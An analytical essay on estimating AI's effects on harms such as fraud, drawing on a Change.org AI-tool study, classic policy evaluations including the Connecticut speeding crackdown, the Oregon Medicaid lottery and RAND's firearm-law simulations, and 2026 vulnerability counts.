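In 2023, the petition site Change.org gave its users an AI writing tool that used an OpenAI model to draft a petition from a short description of a cause. The tool launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October, and in Australia in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* attributes the delay to internal logistics, citing two employees. For eleven weeks, Australian users lacked a tool that similar users in the other three countries had.

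The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions and used 361,635 English-language ones for the main comparison. They took 65 weeks before any access and the eleven weeks of unequal access, and left out the six months of testing in between. For each country and week they calculated a median or a share, then fitted

outcome = country level + week level + β × access + error

where access is 1 for a country with the tool in that week and 0 otherwise. The week level absorbs anything that hit all four countries together, and β is the effect. Before the launch, Australia's trends in text and outcomes showed no significant difference from those of the other three. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends didn't match, so the researchers kept them out of this comparison.

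The intervals below treat all of a country's weeks as related, because access varied by country.

| Measure | Level before | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length, in words | 110 | +54 | 39 to 68 |
| Median reading level, in US school grades | 8 | +1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Variety of vocabulary, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −8.3 to 3.3 |
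| Petitions with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | −11.6 to 1.0 |

The text of the petitions changed a great deal, and the average similarity between pairs rose by 23 per cent. The share of titles containing the word "implement" rose from under 1 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent, and Australia's titles made the same jump when Australia got the tool. That second jump is perhaps the best evidence in the study that the tool caused the change, because any other cause would have had to take effect in three countries in October and in Australia in December.

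Outcomes did not improve, or at least not by more than about three percentage points. Raters who scored 417 petitions found the later ones better written and more persuasive, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, but readers did not sign or comment more. The fall in signatures was clearly significant when the researchers grouped the errors by month (p = 0.001), but not when they grouped them by country, as in the table (p = 0.07). They caution that four countries are too few for grouping by country to be reliable.

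Several checks support the main result. Testing a false launch date of October 2022 produced no significant effects. Synthetic controls built from Australia, New Zealand and India gave similar-sized effects on text, with outcomes again below the counterfactual. An analysis that adjusted for the mix of users and petitions showed no clear change in outcomes in either direction.

The researchers used BSTS for the number of people writing petitions, because that series was seasonal and its trends differed between countries. The estimated effect was −354 users, with an interval from −2,167 to 1,263. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a weekly figure. If it is, the interval is very wide compared with the roughly 3,300 petitions published each week in the three countries, and the finding that participation stayed the same would be weak.

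The paper's interrupted time series (ITS), which dates the change from the start of testing, agrees with the controlled designs about the text. The slopes for length, reading level and vocabulary steepened in the three countries, and less so in Australia. Without a control, the ITS would have wrongly suggested that the tool slightly improved outcomes. The share of petitions with comments and signatures began to climb slightly faster after testing started, but it also climbed faster in Australia, where nobody had the tool.

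The study's evidence is weaker for people who wrote more than one petition. Those who had the tool only for their second petition had 25 per cent lower odds of getting a comment on it than on their first, and the researchers link AI access to significantly worse outcomes. However, second petitions also did worse among writers who never had the tool. The paper's model estimates the difference between the two declines at −0.09 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.12, so chance could easily explain it.

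The main limitation is that Australia is the only control country. It supplied about 200 petitions a week, so chance alone moves the weekly share of its petitions with a comment by more than three points. An event that affected only Australia would also look like an effect of the tool in the opposite direction, and Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second week of the comparison. Such an event could explain the fall in signatures, but the change in the text is far too large to be explained this way.

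Evidence that AI wrote a large share of this year's scam messages would not show that more people fell for them.

### When every group has some AI

Australians were still using AI during those eleven weeks, because they had access to ChatGPT. In the week of 11 December 2023, the researchers' detector flagged 27.7 per cent of Australian petitions as AI-written, against 67.9 per cent in the other countries. It had also flagged 8.8 per cent of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If the detector wrongly flagged human-written petitions at that rate and missed no AI-written ones, the true shares were about 21 and 65 per cent. But it probably missed some Australian petitions written with ChatGPT, because two of its three signals were quirks of Change.org's own tool, so the true Australian share was probably higher.

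The study therefore measures what the researchers wanted to know, which is the effect of putting a tool on the site on top of the AI that people already used. The minister wants to know the total effect of AI, which such a comparison underestimates. If AI raised fraud by 30 per cent in one region and 20 per cent in its control, difference-in-differences on a percentage scale would find an increase of only about 8 per cent (1.30 / 1.20 ≈ 1.08).

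Analysts can still compare groups by how exposed they are:

log(count) = group level + month level + β × exposure × after + error

Exposure is a score for each group, preferably measured before the onset so that AI's effects can't change it. β measures how much more the count rose for each extra unit of exposure. The month level absorbs any effect AI had on all groups equally, so β doesn't include it. The model assumes that, without AI, highly exposed groups would have changed in the same way as less exposed ones.

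The score could come from several places:

- *Language.* Fluent AI text should help foreign fraudsters more in Icelandic or Danish than in English, where templates and fluent writers were always plentiful.
- *Sector.* Banks that accept a customer's voice as proof of identity are more exposed to cloned voices than banks that don't.
- *Access date.* Companies sometimes launch products later in some countries, as Change.org did, though the gaps are short.
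- *Ease of automation.* AI can write an investment pitch, but it can't yet knock on a door and offer to fix the roof.

*Certificates without Electrons* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) measures exposure to AI by distance from data centres. It compares areas near data centres with matched areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large models, and estimates between half and one additional power outage a year near the data centres. Its placebo tests use random release dates and random data centre locations. Developers rarely disclose when and where they train a model, so the study relies mainly on release dates, which are a weak guide to training because training comes earlier. It has verified training details for only four models.

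The study's strongest evidence comes from data centres with their own generators. The theory predicted that these sites would absorb spikes in demand instead of passing them on to the grid, and the effect on power quality did reverse there. Other causes, such as a heatwave or an ageing local grid, would not obviously spare the same sites.

The fraud agency can do this too, by writing down beforehand which categories should rise most, by roughly how much, and which should not rise at all. But other causes may produce the same ranking. A new online portal will also bring in more reports of online scams than of doorstep ones, so a steep rise in easily automated fraud after a portal launch is poor evidence for AI. Comparing scams in different languages is a better test here, because a portal that serves victims equally in every language is unlikely to increase reports of scams in one language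 more than in another.

The British figures give this prediction only modest support. Investment fraud is the most common type of fraud in reports where victims mention AI, but ONS attributes the 11 per cent rise in survey-measured fraud to a 13 per cent rise in bank and credit account fraud, which the survey counts separately from investment scams. AI could still be involved, since some victims believe that criminals used cloned voices to get past telephone banking checks.

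### Counting the cases that involved AI

Individual cases can limit AI's share of a rise even when no control exists. If AI prevents no frauds, and frauds without AI in them would have happened anyway, then AI cannot have added more frauds than the number that involved it:

largest share of the rise that AI can explain = cases involving AI now / size of the rise

The lower limit is zero, because criminals may have used AI in frauds they would have committed without it.

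The agency counts 1,300 reports a month against an expected 1,120. Suppose it draws 200 of the month's reports at random, and investigators examine the recordings, messages and images and find AI in 16 of them. That is 8 per cent, or 104 reports a month, so AI can explain at most 58 per cent of the 180 extra reports. But because the sample is small, the 95 per cent interval for the share of reports involving AI runs from 5.0 to 12.6 per cent, and at the upper end AI could explain 91 per cent of the rise. If investigators found AI in 80 of 1,000 sampled reports, that upper limit would fall to 71 per cent.

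Investigators also make mistakes, and there is a standard correction for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI cases caught − false-positive rate)

If they catch 80 per cent of AI use and never flag a case wrongly, the 8 per cent becomes 10 per cent, and the limit rises from 58 to 72 per cent. They need to measure how often they catch AI use and how often they flag it wrongly, using cases where they already know whether AI was involved, and to repeat the measurement as the fakes improve. A detector that worked in 2024 may miss most of the fakes criminals make in 2026, which would make AI fraud appear to be shrinking.

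If investigators check 300 random reports and find no AI involvement in any, the true share is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided they would have recognised AI. That limit is equivalent to about 13 reports a month, or 7 per cent of the rise.

An AI company can search its user logs for accounts that wrote scam scripts and give investigators the dates and the text. Logs can also reveal uses that leave no trace in what the victim received, such as translating replies or sorting lists of targets. But they cover only that company's models, and a criminal who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no log for any company to search, so logs give only a minimum estimate of AI use.

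British police data on AI use in fraud include only what victims noticed. According to the City of London Police, reports in which victims identified AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26. Total reports from the public rose by about 45,500 in a year that ended three months later. If victims had identified every use of AI, it would account for at most 2 per cent of that rise. Victims miss a lot of AI use, so the true limit is higher. But for AI to account for the whole rise, they would have to notice it in no more than about one in 48 of the frauds that involved it. That is possible for polished text, which leaves nothing to notice, but much less likely for the fake celebrity videos that victims commonly describe. Checking a few hundred randomly selected reports would narrow this range far more than another year of monthly totals.

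The limit fails if AI raises the number of recorded frauds in which it wasn't used. A gang that uses AI for its bookkeeping and target lists has more time for ordinary phone calls, and the extra frauds look as if AI played no part. News about AI scams can also prompt victims to report frauds that had nothing to do with AI. Asking victims why they came forward would identify some of these reports, but only evidence from inside the gangs, such as seized computers, would show that AI had freed up time for more calls.

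## What policy evaluation shows about reliability

Nobody can rerun recent years without AI to check a conclusion about its effects, but researchers have used the same methods for decades to evaluate laws and public programmes. In some of those cases, a randomised trial or a reanalysis shows whether the conclusion was sound. Laws are easier to study than AI, so the methods will probably be no more reliable for AI than they were for laws.

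### A record year and a crackdown

In 1955, 324 people died in car accidents on Connecticut's roads, a record for the decade. On 23 December the governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced that drivers would lose their licence for 30 days on a first speeding conviction. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, a drop of 12.3 per cent, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving forty lives.

*The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) placed the traffic deaths of 1955 and 1956 in a series running from 1951 to 1959. The fall in 1956 was less than half the size of the rise in 1955, and only slightly larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. Even if deaths were independent of each other, chance alone would typically make two such years differ by about 25 deaths, so a fall of 40 isn't remarkable.

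The timing was a bigger problem. Ribicoff acted because 1955 had been so bad, and a very bad year tends to be followed by a better one whatever the governor does.

Campbell and Ross therefore compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per head fell in all five states in 1956, and fell further in Rhode Island than in Connecticut. Over the next three years, Rhode Island's rate climbed while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and its neighbours steadily widened. A return to normal can explain a fall in 1956, but not plausibly a gap that was still growing in 1959.

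The most favourable significance test, which compared Connecticut's change with each neighbour's, gave a borderline one-sided p-value of between 0.05 and 0.07. Campbell and Ross concluded that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had reduced deaths. I think the later years make some effect more likely than not, but Ribicoff's figure of forty lives saved was mostly due to the year he started counting from.

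They also looked for evidence outside the death count. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956, so the state did enforce the crackdown. Because reforms often bring new record-keeping, they checked whether Connecticut had changed how it recorded deaths and found no sign that it had. In Prussia, by contrast, recorded suicides jumped by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the civil service took over the records from local police.

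They also found that the crackdown could have distorted the denominator of the death rate. Earlier versions of the study had estimated miles driven from petrol sales. If the crackdown slowed drivers down, their cars would have used less petrol per mile, so the estimated mileage would have been too low and the death rate per mile too high. The study would then have understated the policy's effect.

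### Regression to the mean

The return to normal after an extreme value is called *regression to the mean*. An extreme month or year is usually extreme partly by luck, and luck doesn't carry over in full:

expected next count = usual level + r × (this count − usual level)

Here r is the correlation between one period's count and the next. The next count should return fully to its usual level if r is 0 and not at all if r is 1. In a series with a trend, the usual level is the trend line.

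Suppose the invented fraud agency averages 1,000 reports a month, with a standard deviation of 100 and no trend. The worst month of a year will average about 1,163 reports. If the agency launches a warning campaign after that month, the next month's count will on average be about 163 lower when months are independent, and roughly 80 lower when half of each month's deviation from the mean carries over to the next. This drop will make the campaign look successful even if it had no effect.

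Campbell and Ross contrast the crackdown with a tornado, which earlier counts can't have caused. AI releases are more like the tornado, because a company doesn't set its launch date by looking at fraud figures. The timing of a release therefore doesn't bias a test at that date, but the choice of series still can. A minister who asks about a count because it has just risen sharply has probably picked one that is high partly by chance, and the next year's excess is likely to be smaller.

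Regulators who act against AI-driven harm are in the same position as Ribicoff. If a regulator restricts a voice-cloning tool after a record quarter for impersonation fraud, fraud will probably fall in the next quarter whether or not the restriction worked, and the regulator will be tempted to credit the restriction.

### Deaths at drinking hours

The British Road Safety Act took effect on 9 October 1967. *Jail Sentences for Driving While Intoxicated in Chicago* explains that it allowed police to breath-test a suspect for alcohol before making an arrest. Road casualties fell, but most of the objections Ribicoff faced would also have applied to a fall in the total.

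*Determining the Social Effects of a Legal Reform* (Ross, Campbell and Glass, 1970) made the case much stronger by dividing casualties by time of day and week. A working breath test should have cut casualties on weekend nights, when many drivers had been drinking, and done little during weekday commuting hours, when pubs were shut. The data showed this pattern. The alcohol chapter of *Traffic Safety* (Science Serving Society, 2004) puts the fall in weekend-night deaths and serious injuries in England and Wales at 66 per cent, one of the largest changes that followed any road-safety measure.

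Most rival explanations don't fit this pattern, because a dry autumn, safer cars or a new way of recording injuries would have lowered the figures for commuters as well. By the earlier waiting-time formula, a 66 per cent change would also stand out within a month, even in a series with monthly noise of 20 per cent.

American drink-driving laws of 1982 are a similar case with a different kind of control. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) describe changes in the trend of road deaths in San Diego, whose law changed that January, and in Arizona, whose law changed that July. El Paso, which changed no relevant law, had no comparable shift near either month. To explain both changes, another cause would have had to affect San Diego around January and Arizona around July, but not El Paso.

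Shadish and colleagues call interrupted time series one of the most powerful designs without random assignment. But textbook examples are chosen because they are clear cases, so they provide little evidence of how often the design works.

### Checking the method against randomised trials

A better test of interrupted time series is to take a randomised trial, drop its control group, and analyse the treated group as if it were an ordinary incident series. If the method is reliable, its estimate should be close to the trial's.

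Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*, compared interrupted time-series estimates with the randomized results of trials that assigned whole clinics, hospitals or care homes at random. Of 524 trials, they judged 89 potentially usable, obtained data from 19 and could use eight, which gave nine comparisons. The 95 per cent confidence intervals from the two methods overlapped in eight of the nine.

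The ninth was a trial of short educational messages to family doctors about diabetes. The share of patients who met a blood-sugar target had been falling, and the fall stopped when the messages began. It stopped at the same time among patients whose doctors received no messages, and nobody has found out why. An analyst with only the treated group's series would have wrongly credited the messages. When Fretheim and colleagues subtracted the control group's series from the treated group's, the result matched the trial's.

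Eight out of nine is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because intervals can overlap even when the estimates differ substantially. In a trial of special hospital units for patients with chest pain, the standard analysis estimated that the units changed the share of patients admitted by +1.5 percentage points (interval −2.7 to 5.8), while interrupted time series estimated a change of −5.2 points (−9.0 to −1.3). The intervals overlap, so the pair counts as agreement, even though one method finds no clear effect and the other finds a clear reduction. If the two estimates were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

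Fretheim and colleagues suspect that the trial's analysis was at fault in that case, because admissions had been rising in the treated hospitals and falling in the others, and the analysis did not account for this. They may be right. A controlled time series gave −8.1 points, even further from the trial's figure.

Five of the nine comparisons also had so few time points that their intervals would overlap with almost any result. Among the four with at least six points on each side, the methods clearly agreed in two. One of those two was a Norwegian trial of advice to doctors on prescribing. An earlier analysis of that trial, reported in Fretheim (2025) in *Evaluating health system interventions*, estimated the effect at 12 per cent using the time series and 9 per cent using the trial.

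### The lottery in Oregon

The worst failure on record comes from a much larger trial. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, for all the uninsured adults who wanted one, so it drew names by lottery. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, used emergency-room records for 24,646 people on the list around Portland, of whom 9,626 had won. Over the following year and a half, losers averaged about one visit each and winners averaged 0.10 more. Baicker and Svoronos then analysed the winners alone, using 72 fortnightly counts of visits.

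| Method | Estimated effect on visits per person |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial | +0.10 |
| Time series, basic model | −0.28 |
| Time series, adjusted for flu | −0.29 |
| Time series, sign-up period modelled separately | −0.07 |
| Time series, dated from each winner's notice | −0.23 |
| Plain before-and-after comparison | +0.04 |

All four time-series estimates have the wrong sign, and three are statistically significant. The before-and-after comparison, which ignores the trend, is closer to the true effect.

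The likely reason is how people joined the list. Sign-up opened in January 2008, and hospitals had good reason to urge uninsured patients to enter. People visiting emergency rooms that winter were therefore more likely to be in the sample, so the sample's visits rose just before the lottery. Economists call this problem *Ashenfelter's dip*, after a study of job-training schemes whose trainees had low earnings just before they enrolled, because losing a job had led them to enrol.

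Segmented regression made the problem worse by treating the rise as a trend and extending it. Under the published coefficients, the basic model's counterfactual rises by about 80 per cent, from 0.021 visits per person per fortnight at the start of 2007 to 0.038 in September 2009. Actual visits did not rise this way, and nearly nine-tenths of the estimated reduction comes from the change of slope.

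Baicker and Svoronos found that the wrong answer held up under several versions of the model, so the agreement between versions that analysts often cite to reassure readers did not show that the result was right. They conclude that whether to use a single series at all matters more than how to model it.

They suggest two checks that need no trial, and both would have given a warning. The first, a search for the largest break in the series, found it at the end of December 2007, just before sign-up opened, rather than when the insurance began. The second, testing for breaks at other dates, found 11 significant ones before the lottery and six after it. Autocorrelation may have produced some of these, but a baseline with that many possible breaks can't support a straight-line forecast.

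The length of the series also mattered. For Oregon's yearly emergency visits per 1,000 people, data up to 2010 showed a highly significant downward change in trend after 2008. With three more years of data, the change disappeared.

On the lenient test, a single series gave an acceptable answer in eight of ten cases (the nine comparisons plus Oregon). With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Of the five comparisons with enough data to be informative, two showed clear agreement. The Harvard PhD Program in Health Policy's page on Svoronos mentions a second comparison in his dissertation, and a remark in the Oregon paper implies that it came out much better. I wouldn't put the reliability of an uncontrolled series much above a half, and I would put it lower for any group that selected itself.

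A problem much like Oregon's arises with AI. Companies often buy AI-based fraud defences after a bad run of attacks, so a single time series from those companies would probably overstate the defences' effect.

### Invented laws in real data

A simulation can check thousands of verdicts, compared with only one for a trial. Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018) ran such a simulation at RAND, an American research institute, for *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*. They started with the states' real firearm death rates from 1979 to 2014. In each run they picked 3, 15 or 35 states at random, gave each an invented law with a random start date, and applied more than 100 statistical methods, including most of those common in gun law research. Since the laws didn't exist, every statistically significant effect was a false positive.

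In other runs they raised or lowered the death rates in the chosen states by an amount equal to 1,000 deaths a year nationwide, about 3 per cent of the total. They then counted how often each method detected the change, after adjusting every method to a 5 per cent false positive rate.

| Method | False positives (should be 5%) | Real effects found, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, weighted by population, uncorrected errors | 62% | – |
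| The same, with errors grouped by state | 20% | 9% |
| Preferred model, based on the previous year's rate | 3% | 21% |

The standard method, with no correction for autocorrelation, gave a false positive in more than half of the runs. Grouping the errors by state, the usual remedy, still produced false positives at four times the intended rate. The "robust" standard errors that many researchers add for safety usually made the false positive rate worse.

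The preferred model predicts each state's deaths from its rate in the previous year, and estimates the law's effect only from the years when that effect should be phasing in. It accounts for regression to the mean directly, because its predictions move an unusually high or low state about a tenth of the way back to the national average each year. Difference-in-differences does not correct for this regression if states pass laws because their death rates are high.

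Difference-in-differences can also make a law appear to cause a change that happened before it. Suppose a state's death rate falls by two per 100,000 relative to other states in year 5 of a 20-year series and stays down, and the state passes a law in year 10. The average relative rate after the law is one death per 100,000 lower than the average before it, so the law appears to have saved lives. An analyst who compares the years before and after ChatGPT's release could likewise attribute to AI a rise that began in 2020.

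Even the preferred model rarely found the real effect, especially when it arrived gradually.

| States with the law | Effect found, immediate | Effect found, phased in over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 15 | 27% | 12% |
| 35 | 50% | 22% |

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. When a test has a 21 per cent chance of finding an effect, an estimate must be at least 1.7 times the true effect to be significant, so any significant estimate for a law that saves 1,000 lives would be 1,700 or more. At 10 per cent power, the minimum is almost three times the true effect. With three states and a gradual effect, 18 per cent of the preferred model's significant results had the wrong sign, and other models did worse, at up to 37 per cent.

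These figures are sobering for anyone monitoring AI, because its effects are similar in size to the change of about 3 per cent that Schell and colleagues were looking for. A doubling of AI-labelled complaints, for example, would add 2.2 per cent to the FBI's total. Schell and colleagues had 36 years of complete records from 50 states and knew the exact date of every law.

Research on gun laws shows how widely estimates can differ under these conditions. *Justify your model*, a set of slides by Schell, Morral and colleagues, lists seven estimates of how laws on carrying concealed guns affect murder, based on much the same data. They range from a 5 per cent fall to a 7 per cent rise. One researcher, Grambsch, found a significant rise of 6 per cent with one model and a rise of 1 per cent with another. Turner and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between methods on health data.

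The RAND team recommends reporting the range of effects that fit the data, with a probability for each, instead of only whether the effect is statistically significant. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) later used this approach on the real laws in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*. It would also suit a minister asking about AI, though the range will often include zero.

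### Australian gun deaths after 1996

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. In response, Australia's governments banned semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and bought them back from their owners. Firearm deaths were already falling, so the dispute is over whether they fell faster afterwards.

Chapman and colleagues (2006) used data from 1979 to 2003 to compare how fast firearm deaths fell before and after Australia's gun law. Firearm suicide and firearm homicide both fell at least twice as fast after the law. The change was statistically significant for suicide (p = 0.007) but not for homicide (p = 0.15). They also reported 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the law and none in the ten and a half years after it.

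Baker and McPhedran (2007) fitted an ARIMA model to the years before the law and compared its forecast with what followed. They found a possible effect only on firearm suicide, and they thought other changes in society could also explain that result. Lee and Suardi (2010) searched for breaks at unknown dates and found no sign of a large effect on suicide or homicide.

The most important choice was whether to use the law's known date. A search over all dates must meet a higher threshold, so ignoring the known date reduced statistical power. A forecast from 18 yearly figures is also weak. Baicker and Svoronos put the minimum for ARIMA at 100 data points.

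The three teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. None found a significant change in firearm homicide, and two found firearm suicide lower than the old trend implied. A finding of "no large effect" is also compatible with a moderate effect, particularly when the test has little power.

### Youth suicide and a television series

Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide, at the end of March 2017. Bridge and colleagues (2019) used data from earlier years to forecast monthly American suicide rates, and found that the rate among 10- to 17-year-olds exceeded the forecast after the release. The excess was only among boys. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2020) gives their estimate as 195 additional suicides.

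Daniel Romer, the centre's research director, doubted the result for two reasons, which he explains in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020). He expected a story about a girl to affect girls more than boys, and the forecast left out a strong upward trend among boys from 2016 to 2017. When he fitted a model that included the trend, the increase for boys in April was no larger than the one in March, before anyone could have watched the series, and he found no effect in the later months.

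Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* that Romer's own model gave a significant increase for boys in April (0.173, interval 0.011 to 0.335), which his abstract didn't make clear. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* that the March increase had been just as large.

The estimated effect of *13 Reasons Why* depended on how the analysis handled the trend in suicide rates. If boys' rates were already rising and the forecast left out that rise, every later month would look like an excess, which would be wrongly attributed to the show's release. Bridge and colleagues are right about the April figure, but their method also found an excess in March, before the release could have had an effect. Their results for girls also count against them, because they didn't show the strong effect the team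 had reportedly predicted. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Controversy continues over 13 Reasons Why* quotes Romer as saying that the team had expected it.

Romer goes too far in the other direction when he suggests that a small, non-significant rise among girls might combine protective and harmful effects, because monthly national rates can't show that. He proposes weekly data, which would at least separate the days before the release from those after.

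### What past verdicts had that AI usually lacks

| Case | Date | Specific prediction | Size of change | Comparison | Did the verdict hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British breath test | Sharp | Weekend nights, not commuting hours | −66% | Commuting hours | Yes |
| Connecticut speeding | Sharp, but set after a record year | None | −12%, within usual swings | Four neighbouring states | Unresolved |
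| Oregon insurance, single series | Spread over six months | None | About +10% in the trial | None | No, wrong sign |
| Australian gun law | Sharp | Gun deaths only | Faster fall on an already falling trend | None | Disputed |
| *13 Reasons Why* | Sharp | Girls more than boys, which failed | Hard to tell from the trend | Other age groups | Disputed |

Four of the five cases had a sharp date, but only one verdict held up, so a sharp date was not enough. Most AI-driven harms don't have a sharp date at all. The British case stands out because casualties changed a lot during the hours when the law should have mattered and not at other hours.

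Analysts can do little about the size of AI's effect except choose a narrow category in which AI could plausibly account for much of the harm. Good controls are scarce for the reasons given earlier. The petition site study had them because the company decided who got the tool and when, but a government agency monitoring fraud cannot control access to chatbots in this way.

Specific predictions take less work, and few analysts of AI harm make them. The fraud agency could look for an effect at particular hours, like the one at pub closing time. Human callers work shifts, but an AI voice system can call at any hour, so if AI is behind a rise in scam calls, perhaps the share made outside the gangs' usual hours should grow. The agency would need to write down this prediction before looking at the times of the calls.

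Evidence that the suspected cause was operating would also help. In Connecticut, that evidence was a more than twentyfold rise in licence suspensions. The equivalent for AI is a measure of how much criminals use it, and almost no incident series comes with one.

Although agencies can't control when AI arrives, they can randomize when their own countermeasures start. An agency introducing a new call-blocking system in 20 regions, for example, could draw lots for the order and start two regions a month. Regression to the mean would then affect early and late regions alike, the regions still waiting would act as controls, and the agency would learn whether the system works without relying on a single time series.

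## A worked case, the software vulnerability counts of 2026

Between January and mid-November 2026, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained about 100,000 entries, roughly twice as many as in all of 2025. AI tools for finding flaws improved greatly over the same months. Several organisations published forecasts before the rise and explanations during it, so the record shows what an analyst could have concluded at each date.

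### Who issues the entries

Each entry in the catalogue is a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives one flaw a number that everyone can use. No agency searches for flaws to list. More than 400 companies and software projects number the flaws in their own products. A few organisations cover the rest, including GitHub, which numbers flaws in open-source software, and the security company VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that nobody else has claimed.

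A flaw enters the count only after someone has found and reported it and an issuer has given it a number. None of these steps requires an attack, so the count measures the work of finding and filing flaws. One issuer can raise the count by hiring more staff.

The daily figures follow office routines. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that only 8.1 per cent of the entries from January to April appeared at weekends. On 25 March issuers published 619 entries, compared with a daily average of about 170, mostly because Patchstack (which covers add-ons for WordPress websites), Linux and Apple released batches on the same day. An entry's date is the day it joined the catalogue, which may be long after someone found the flaw.

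### February to June: one count and two baselines

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who deal with cyberattacks, forecasts the number of CVEs each year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the February forecast as a median of 59,427, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The ends of the interval are the median multiplied and divided by 1.98, so a doubling and a halving were equally likely under the model. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) quotes FIRST as calling a total of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible".

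The median was close to the existing trend. Trend Micro (2026) gives about 40,000 CVEs for 2024 and 48,185 for 2025, a rise of 20 per cent. The median implied a further rise of 23 per cent. Growth was faster over a longer period. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, reports that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, or about 29 per cent a year.

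In early May Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, compared the first four months with a model's forecast. Issuers had published 20,293 CVEs, 46 per cent more than the forecast of 13,873. The model's forecast for the full year was 43,757. Gamblin calls this FIRST's February forecast but doesn't explain why it differs from the median FIRST published, which was 59,427.

A total of 43,757 would have been 9 per cent below 2025's, although the catalogue had been growing quickly for years. The 20,293 CVEs in the first four months are equivalent to about 60,900 a year, almost exactly the published median. The next table divides each yearly total among the months in the same proportions as Gamblin's model, which puts slightly less than a third of the year's CVEs before May.

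| Baseline | Total for 2026 | Expected by the end of April | Actual count compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly model in Gamblin's comparison | 43,757 | 13,873 | +46% |
| 2025 growth repeated | 58,000 | 18,400 | +10% |
| FIRST's published median | 59,427 | 18,800 | +8% |
| Average growth since 2020 repeated | 62,400 | 19,800 | +3% |

The first row shows a large break and the others show little or none. More data would not have settled the disagreement, which was about the counterfactual rather than noise. An analyst writing in early May could fairly have said that the catalogue was growing about as fast as before, perhaps slightly faster.

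March is a possible exception. The count rose by 34 per cent from February, whereas Gamblin's model had forecast a 10 per cent rise. That comparison would change little if the model's forecasts were too high or too low overall. Two Patchstack batches supplied 516 of March's 5,930 entries, so part of the rise may be due to the timing of publication. Cisco's threat-intelligence unit, Talos, also noted the March rise but left open whether better disclosure procedures, busier researchers or more flaws in the software had caused it (Cisco Talos, 2026).

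### Which issuers added the entries

Gamblin's breakdown by issuer tells us more than the total does.

| Issuer | January to April 2025 | January to April 2026 | Change | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 | Larger staff, numbers for old advisories |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 | Numbers for unclaimed flaws |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 | More reports from its community |
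| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 | Steady growth |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 | More frequent disclosure |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 | Partly AI-assisted searching |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 | Companies number their own flaws |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 | Fewer WordPress entries |

GitHub had expanded the team that reviews its security advisories and was giving CVE numbers to older advisories that had never had one. This *backfilling* adds entries without anyone finding a new flaw. Without the growth at GitHub and VulnCheck, the four-month count would have been 15,954, a pace of about 47,900 a year, almost the same as the total for 2025.

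Gamblin overstates the role of these two issuers in writing that they explain the overshoot "almost entirely". Their combined growth of 4,339 is about two thirds of the 6,420 excess. The two figures also measure different things, since the first is growth over the previous year and the second is the excess over a forecast.

Some of GitHub's new entries may also describe newly found flaws. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) quotes Madison Oliver Ficorilli, a manager at GitHub, who wrote in April that vulnerability reports on the site had quadrupled between January and March compared with the previous 90 days. The number of people reporting more than doubled, and no one reporter sent more than about 3 per cent of the reports. That looks like a broad change in behaviour, but the figures count reports rather than confirmed flaws, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck said that worthless AI-written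 submissions made up much of the early rise in disclosures. Comparing the date of each GitHub advisory with the date of its CVE would separate backfilled advisories from newly found flaws, because a backfilled advisory is much older than its CVE number.

AI's recorded contribution was tiny. Gamblin puts AI-discovered flaws at less than 1 per cent of the total to the end of April, and VulnCheck had traced 40 CVEs to researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

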